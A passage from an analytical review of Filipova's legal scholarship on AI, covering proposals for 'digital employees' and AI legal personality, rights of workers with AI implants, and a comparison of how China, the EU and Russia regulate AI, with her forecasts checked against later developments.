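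Filipova and Tomashevski turned this into the concept of a "digital employment relationship" in 2025. They argue that a growing share of employment will move into virtual space and that new kinds of employee and employer may appear there. In a 2026 paper, they define both, describing a digital employee as an AI system that carries out work tasks by itself and has intellectual abilities comparable to a human's. It can work for long periods without a break and cooperate with people and other AI systems.

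Robots could qualify, but Tomashevski and Filipova think software is developing faster, because better robots also depend on progress in materials. Their leading candidate is the "embodied virtual agent", which, despite its name, has no physical body and operates in an environment that mixes the virtual and the real. It acts with growing independence, whereas a person controls a digital avatar.

A digital employer is either a legal person or a labour platform whose hiring, management and pay are automated. A company with an automated personnel department is already a legal person, so the label changes little for companies. The authors regard a platform as a program, so it could be an employer in its own right only if the law gave it legal personality. They expect platforms to become quasi-subjects as AI advances, while the operators keep ultimate control.

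They write that AI would need to reach at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), and at most artificial superintelligence, to qualify for legal personality. Recognition would come first in civil law, then in labour law. They submitted the paper in August 2025 and write that AGI may arrive within five years, or by about 2030. They attribute this estimate to unnamed experts. It matches the early end of Hinton's forecast, which Filipova cited in 2024.

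Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't show that an AI system should be an employee. Civil-law personality could at least be useful in contracts, but labour law protects people who get tired, fall ill and need wages to live. A system that works around the clock doesn't need paid leave. Tomashevski and Filipova don't explain which labour-law protections it would need, though they think digital employees might one day have trade unions.

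Filipova's 2019 book contains a strong argument against making robots workers. Russian law promises workers equal opportunities for promotion, taking their productivity into account. She warned that if robots became workers, this principle would favour them over people because robots are more productive. She proposed rewriting the principle. It would be simpler not to make robots workers, and Krylov's definition supports this approach. For labour law, he treats AI as a computer program that an employee or employer uses.

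The 2026 paper also departs from Filipova's earlier position on liability. She had proposed that a human always bear final responsibility for an electronic agent, but the paper would divide liability between the AI quasi-subject and the company in whose interest it works. If software wrongly dismissed the stock clerk, she might have to claim part of her compensation from a program that may own nothing. On current law, the paper takes the safer view that the employer is responsible for discrimination by its algorithms, even though someone else developed them.

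The 2025 paper proposes adding norms on digital employment to labour legislation. The 2026 paper describes its proposals as an invitation to debate, "not intended to result in immediate amendments". The journal accepted the 2026 paper on 30 October 2025, five weeks before the 2025 paper came out, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a retreat. More likely, the authors want the norms ready for when their conditions are met.

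### Employees with implants

Cyborg employees are already subjects of law, but Filipova wants a special status for people with complex AI implants or prostheses. Simple devices such as today's cochlear implants would not qualify a person for this status.

Tomashevski and Filipova list three rights for employees: to keep their devices unless they are illegal or dangerous to others, to control the devices themselves, and not to face discrimination from employers for having them. In return, employees would have to avoid endangering others with the devices and keep confidential any information the devices record about other people. The right to keep a device would matter most where the employer paid for it, because a worker who resigned might otherwise have to return something that had become part of her body.

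In 2019 Filipova pointed out that employers might also discriminate in favour of enhanced workers, so that people without implants would need protection. Banning enhancement for healthy people would treat them worse than disabled people who receive the same device, while denying it to disabled people would take away their chance of an equal life. She cites the runner Oscar Pistorius, whose artificial legs led people to ask whether they restored a normal ability or gave him an advantage. An employer comparing two applicants would face the same question, and the rights in the 2026 paper don't settle it.

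There is probably time to work on it. In 2019 Filipova expected leading countries to take up the regulation of such workers within five to seven years. In 2025 the implant company Neuralink was still looking for paralysed volunteers for its trials. The 2026 paper cites an estimate that devices that enhance thinking will be widely used in about 15 years. Companies that develop them expect it to take about half as long.

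## What does Filipova say about AI rules in China, the European Union and Russia?

Filipova considers China's AI rules more flexible and the European Union's more systematic, and she thinks Russia has so far regulated AI lightly. She does not say which model Russia should follow. Her comparison relies on a distinction between horizontal regulation, in which one law covers AI across all fields, and vertical regulation, in which separate acts each deal with a narrow problem. Her 2024 article on China draws this distinction, and the 2025 edition of her textbook extends the comparison to more countries, including Russia.

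### How China built its rules

Filipova divides China's regulation of AI into two stages. The first, from 2017 to 2021, produced mostly plans and ethical principles. The central document was a 2017 government plan to make China competitive in AI by 2020 and the world leader by 2030. Under a 2021 ethics code, people may stop dealing with an AI system at any point.

The second stage began in 2021, when China adopted binding laws on data security and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, then issued rules for particular technologies:

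- Since March 2022, users can switch off algorithmic recommendations and ask for an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests. Platforms must also prevent exploitative conditions for couriers and drivers.
- Since January 2023, companies that offer tools for generating images, video, sound or text must label the results as synthetic and register their algorithms.
- Since August 2023, interim rules have covered generative AI services. They also ask courts and officials to be cautious and tolerant towards AI.

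Filipova expects a general AI law to open the third stage. In August 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model draft of such a law. Activities on a "negative list" would need official approval, while all others would need only registration. The draft did not include the list, so developers could not tell which procedure would apply.

Filipova identifies five features of the Chinese approach:

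1. It is responsive. The authorities react quickly to a new technology with a document that sets out general principles.
2. It is iterative. They adopt an act, see how it works, and then revise or replace it.
3. It is sectoral, which makes it vertical in her terms.
4. It includes ideological control, such as the censorship of algorithms.
5. Administrative bodies have wide discretion and can use bylaws to create many exceptions to the laws.

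She sees the first two features as strengths. China was the first country to regulate several matters, including the licensing of advanced models that may threaten public safety, and it can correct its rules as the technology changes. It also learns from others' rules, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which influenced its 2021 law on personal information.

The main drawback she finds is that similar norms appear in different acts, because several bodies with poorly defined powers want to regulate AI. In 2021, for example, the Supreme People's Court issued a provision on face recognition for civil disputes, and in 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published its own draft rules on face recognition.

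Her other major criticism concerns privacy. She writes that face recognition helps to keep order but makes possible a "social ranking" in which automatically recorded offences reduce a person's access to jobs, services and travel. Her description, based on a 2018 source, makes the system sound more unified than it is. Some cities have tried scoring their residents, but China has never had a single national score for every citizen.

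Filipova also cites the draft rules on face recognition as evidence of flexibility, because they followed accusations of human rights violations. But the rules restrict hotels, banks and airports, while the police and state security agencies still use the technology widely. The rules therefore do little to address complaints about state surveillance.

The fifth feature also weakens her case that the Chinese approach helps developers. She argues that investors and entrepreneurs need clear "rules of the game". If an agency can change those rules through a bylaw, a company may find them harder to predict than a strict law that stays the same.

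### Another Russian view of China

Yulia Kharitonova, who reviewed Filipova's textbook before publication, draws more direct lessons for Russia. In *Правовые подходы к регулированию искусственного интеллекта* ("Legal approaches to regulating AI"), Kharitonova (2025) argues that Russian lawyers have paid too little attention to China compared with the EU. She agrees with Filipova that China regulates AI in segments and by small steps. She thinks China's experience, together with Russia's legal experiments, would let Russia write narrow rules for particular kinds of AI.

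In her textbook, Filipova finds only the beginnings of a risk-based approach in China, in the unadopted draft law. Kharitonova shows that the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already classify services by criteria such as the number of users, the importance of the data, and the service's capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people. A service with that capacity must register and assess its own security. Kharitonova has the better argument because these rules are in force.

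She also thinks China's method suits generative AI better than the EU's. As she describes it, China is moving from ranking products by risk to ranking the different risks that one product creates. For example, a chatbot's provider would have to take stronger precautions against it revealing information that threatens national security than against it insulting a private person. But the EU also regulates AI partly by use, so the contrast is less sharp than she suggests.

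Kharitonova is also more sympathetic to ideological control than Filipova. Chinese providers of generative AI must respect "core socialist values", and Kharitonova considers this consistent with Russia's growing legal protection of traditional spiritual and moral values. Filipova counts the requirement among the barriers developers face in China, though she adds that ideology influences regulation in other countries too. The requirement is hard for companies to follow because it is much vaguer than a duty to label generated videos. Copying it in Russia would give officials more discretion and make the rules less predictable.

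### Why Filipova calls the EU rigid

The EU's AI Act is her main example of horizontal regulation. Her textbook explains its four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans practices such as social scoring, manipulation that bypasses a person's free will, and emotion recognition at work or in education.
- **High risk:** systems used in areas such as hiring, exams, credit scoring and critical infrastructure must meet strict safety requirements and remain under human control.
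- **Moderate risk:** people have a right to know that they are dealing with AI.
- **Minimal risk:** spam filters, most video games and similar products face no special restrictions.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers must prepare technical documentation, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

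Filipova calls the EU's approach rigid for two main reasons. The EU set out to control harm, whereas China set out to use AI's potential, and the EU puts individual rights first even where this slows innovation. Drawing on her 2023 article *Artificial intelligence: European approach to regulation*, she also notes that the EU legislates more slowly than a single state because 27 countries must reconcile their positions. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force only in August 2024.

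The Act is strict in places, but some of her evidence is weak. The textbook says most researchers consider it the world's most restrictive AI measure, yet the only source it cites is a 2021 paper on the likely costs of the first draft. It also makes the Act look stricter than it is. It says providers of moderate-risk systems must assess the systems' compliance before selling them, but the Act requires this of high-risk systems. The textbook also treats systems used by social networks with more than 45 million users as high-risk. The European Parliament proposed this in 2023 for the networks' recommendation systems, but the final Act left it out.

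The textbook understates the maximum fine, giving it as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual profit. The Act bases the percentage on turnover, which is usually far larger.

### An illustration: face recognition at a hotel

The table applies the rules, as Filipova describes them, to a hotel that installs a camera at its entrance to recognise guests. For China, she used the 2023 draft, which she expected the authorities to adopt in 2024. They issued the final version in March 2025.

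| What the hotel does | China (2023 draft) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Lets guests in by recognising their faces | Legal, if guests can choose another way to prove their identity | Not on her list of banned practices; duties depend on the level of risk |
| Uses the images to infer guests' religion | Legal only with consent or for national security | Banned |
| Reads the receptionist's emotions | She mentions no specific ban | Banned |
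| Lets the police identify passers-by in real time | The draft does not restrict the police | Legal only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, and under strict conditions |

The Chinese rule is easier for the hotel manager to use because it deals directly with entrances. Filipova's summary of the EU's four levels does not show which level the camera belongs to. Under the Act itself, that depends on what the camera does. Confirming that a guest is the person who made the booking does not by itself make a system high-risk, but a system that picks people out of a crowd without their participation generally is high-risk.

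European guests may still be able to refuse a face scan on entry, because the GDPR also applies and a hotel would normally need their explicit and free consent to process their facial data. Calling one system "flexible" and the other "rigid" therefore overstates how much the EU rules and the Chinese draft differ on entry. They differ most in the last row, where only the EU rules limit the state.

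### How her forecasts have turned out

Filipova wrote in 2024 that the AI Act was unlikely to become a world model as the GDPR had, partly because China had moved ahead of the EU in making rules. So far she seems to be right about the Act as a whole. According to her textbook, most countries prefer softer rules, and Britain, Japan and Singapore were in no hurry to pass a general AI law. The Act's risk-based approach, however, has spread much further. In the textbook, she predicts that it will become the most common feature of AI legislation and describes a South Korean bill that borrows it in a milder form.

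It is too early to settle the question because other countries have not yet seen how the Act's main duties work in practice. An amendment postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It also banned "nudification" apps starting in December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

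The EU relaxed one part of its law and tightened another within two years of its entry into force, which counts against the idea that a horizontal law must be rigid. The changes fit Filipova's forecast in the textbook that the EU would start correcting its approach after 2026, though they came slightly earlier.

Her second forecast, made cautiously in 2024, was that China would move from separate acts towards a general law. In the textbook, she suggested that the second stage would last until 2025 or 2026. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) that in November 2026 China's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This supports her view that regulation would expand, but China could keep the promise by passing further narrow acts rather than a general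 law. Kharitonova gives a reason to expect slow progress. Although the government included an AI law in its plans for 2023–2024, many in China want to combine legislation with technical standards and ethical norms.

Filipova's third forecast, that regulation would grow in the United States, was only partly right. She expected the EU's Act and China's new rules to stimulate American legislation, and she reported that many experts saw 2024 as a landmark year. States did pass new laws, including one in Tennessee protecting people's voices against AI imitation and one in California requiring AI providers to offer a free tool for detecting generated content. But federal policy changed direction after the 2024 election. The textbook already describes deregulation as the trend for 2025, and that January President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that Filipova had treated as a step towards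 comprehensive regulation. In her original forecast, she gave too little weight to a change of government.

### Russia's soft approach

Filipova places Russia closer to the United States than to the EU or China. Her textbook describes Russian regulation as soft, vertical and risk-based, leaving much to companies' own ethical codes. She mostly describes the rules and rarely says what Russia should do.

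The National Strategy called for the necessary legal conditions by 2024 and a flexible system of regulation by 2030, one that would both protect people and encourage AI. A 2020 government concept filled in the approach. Restrictive rules should apply only where AI creates an objectively high risk of harm. Filipova sets out these aims without judging whether Russia met the 2024 target. The laws she lists suggest that it did so only in part, because they deal with experiments and a few specific uses:

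- Federal Law No. 123-FZ of April 2020 set up the AI experiment in Moscow.
- Federal Law No. 258-FZ of July 2020 allows experimental legal regimes, also called "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can develop new technologies under special rules.
- A 2023 amendment requires websites to tell users about recommendation algorithms and publish the rules for using them. The regulator can block a site that does not comply.
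- Another 2023 law covers ships that sail without a crew.

Filipova presents the experimental regimes as a way to develop technologies that existing law does not yet regulate adequately. She does not report what any of them achieved, so her account gives no basis for deciding whether Russia should use more of them.

Filipova is more critical of ethics codes. An alliance of large technology companies, including Sber and Yandex, prepared Russia's 2021 code with two government bodies. Under the code, humans always bear responsibility for the consequences of using AI, which agrees with Filipova's own view of electronic agents. But nobody faces legal liability for breaking it. She accepts that such codes encourage public debate, but she also thinks they show large developers' wish to delay binding law. The companies' role in drafting the Russian code supports this judgement, which is one of her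 clearest on Russian policy.

She does not want to ban AI development either. She cites Britain's 1865 Red Flag Act, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of a vehicle, and blames it for destroying the country's early car industry. The example is weaker evidence than she claims, because the law was aimed at heavy steam vehicles and came about twenty years before the first practical petrol car. Her broader point, that excessive rules can cause a country to lose an industry to its neighbours, does not depend on this case.

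### Does she want a general AI law for Russia?

Filipova takes no clear position on whether Russia should pass a general AI law, amend the laws for each sector, or do both. She writes that no model is best for every state, because states have different values and legal systems. Her proposals, which concern the Civil Code and the Labour Code, could be adopted with or without a general law.

Filipova criticises the fragmentation of American law and the duplication in China, which would favour a general law. But she also argues that the EU's comprehensive approach holds back innovation, which would favour separate amendments.

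Her classification confuses the scope of a law with its strictness. The textbook treats the EU's horizontal law as the example of a hard approach and China's vertical rules as a hybrid of hard and soft, but a law's scope does not determine how strict it is. The South Korean bill she describes would cover the whole AI industry and still be much milder than the EU's Act, while a narrow Chinese act can prohibit the publication of unlabelled AI content. Russia could therefore adopt a general law with light duties, and her objection to European rigidity would not apply to it.

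Russian policy has changed since she finished the textbook. She reported that a new government concept, planned for 2025, did not provide for an AI law and gave preference to regulation by sector. She also described an attempt to combine the rules on digital technology in a Digital Code, which a presidential council on civil legislation had declined to support. By March 2026, however, there was a draft federal law on AI, which Paschenko analysed that month. It had not passed by then, so AI still came under the separate acts, the experimental regimes and general laws such as the Civil Code.

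The draft gives new importance to Begishev and Tomashevski's objections about guiding principles and branches of law. The textbook does list principles for AI law: the priority of human rights and of the security of society and the state, transparency, equal access, and a person's right to refuse AI. Filipova attributes the list to other lawyers but adds that its main idea is respect for human dignity in a people-centred society.

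The first objection is therefore too strong if it means that Filipova offers no principles, but it is fair about how to balance innovation against citizens' rights. The right to refuse AI would settle the hotel case, since a guest could ask for an ordinary check at reception. The list is less helpful if a developer wants thousands of patients' records to train a system that detects cancer, because privacy then conflicts with a medical benefit and Filipova does not explain how a legislator should choose between them.

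The textbook mentions that some lawyers want a separate "robot law", but Filipova does not endorse the idea. Her chapters on criminal, civil, labour and other law suggest that she sees AI rules as spread across these branches. A general law could still define AI and set common duties, while the Labour Code covered dismissal by software and the Civil Code covered compensation. She would need to say which rules belong in the general law before her work could guide its drafting.
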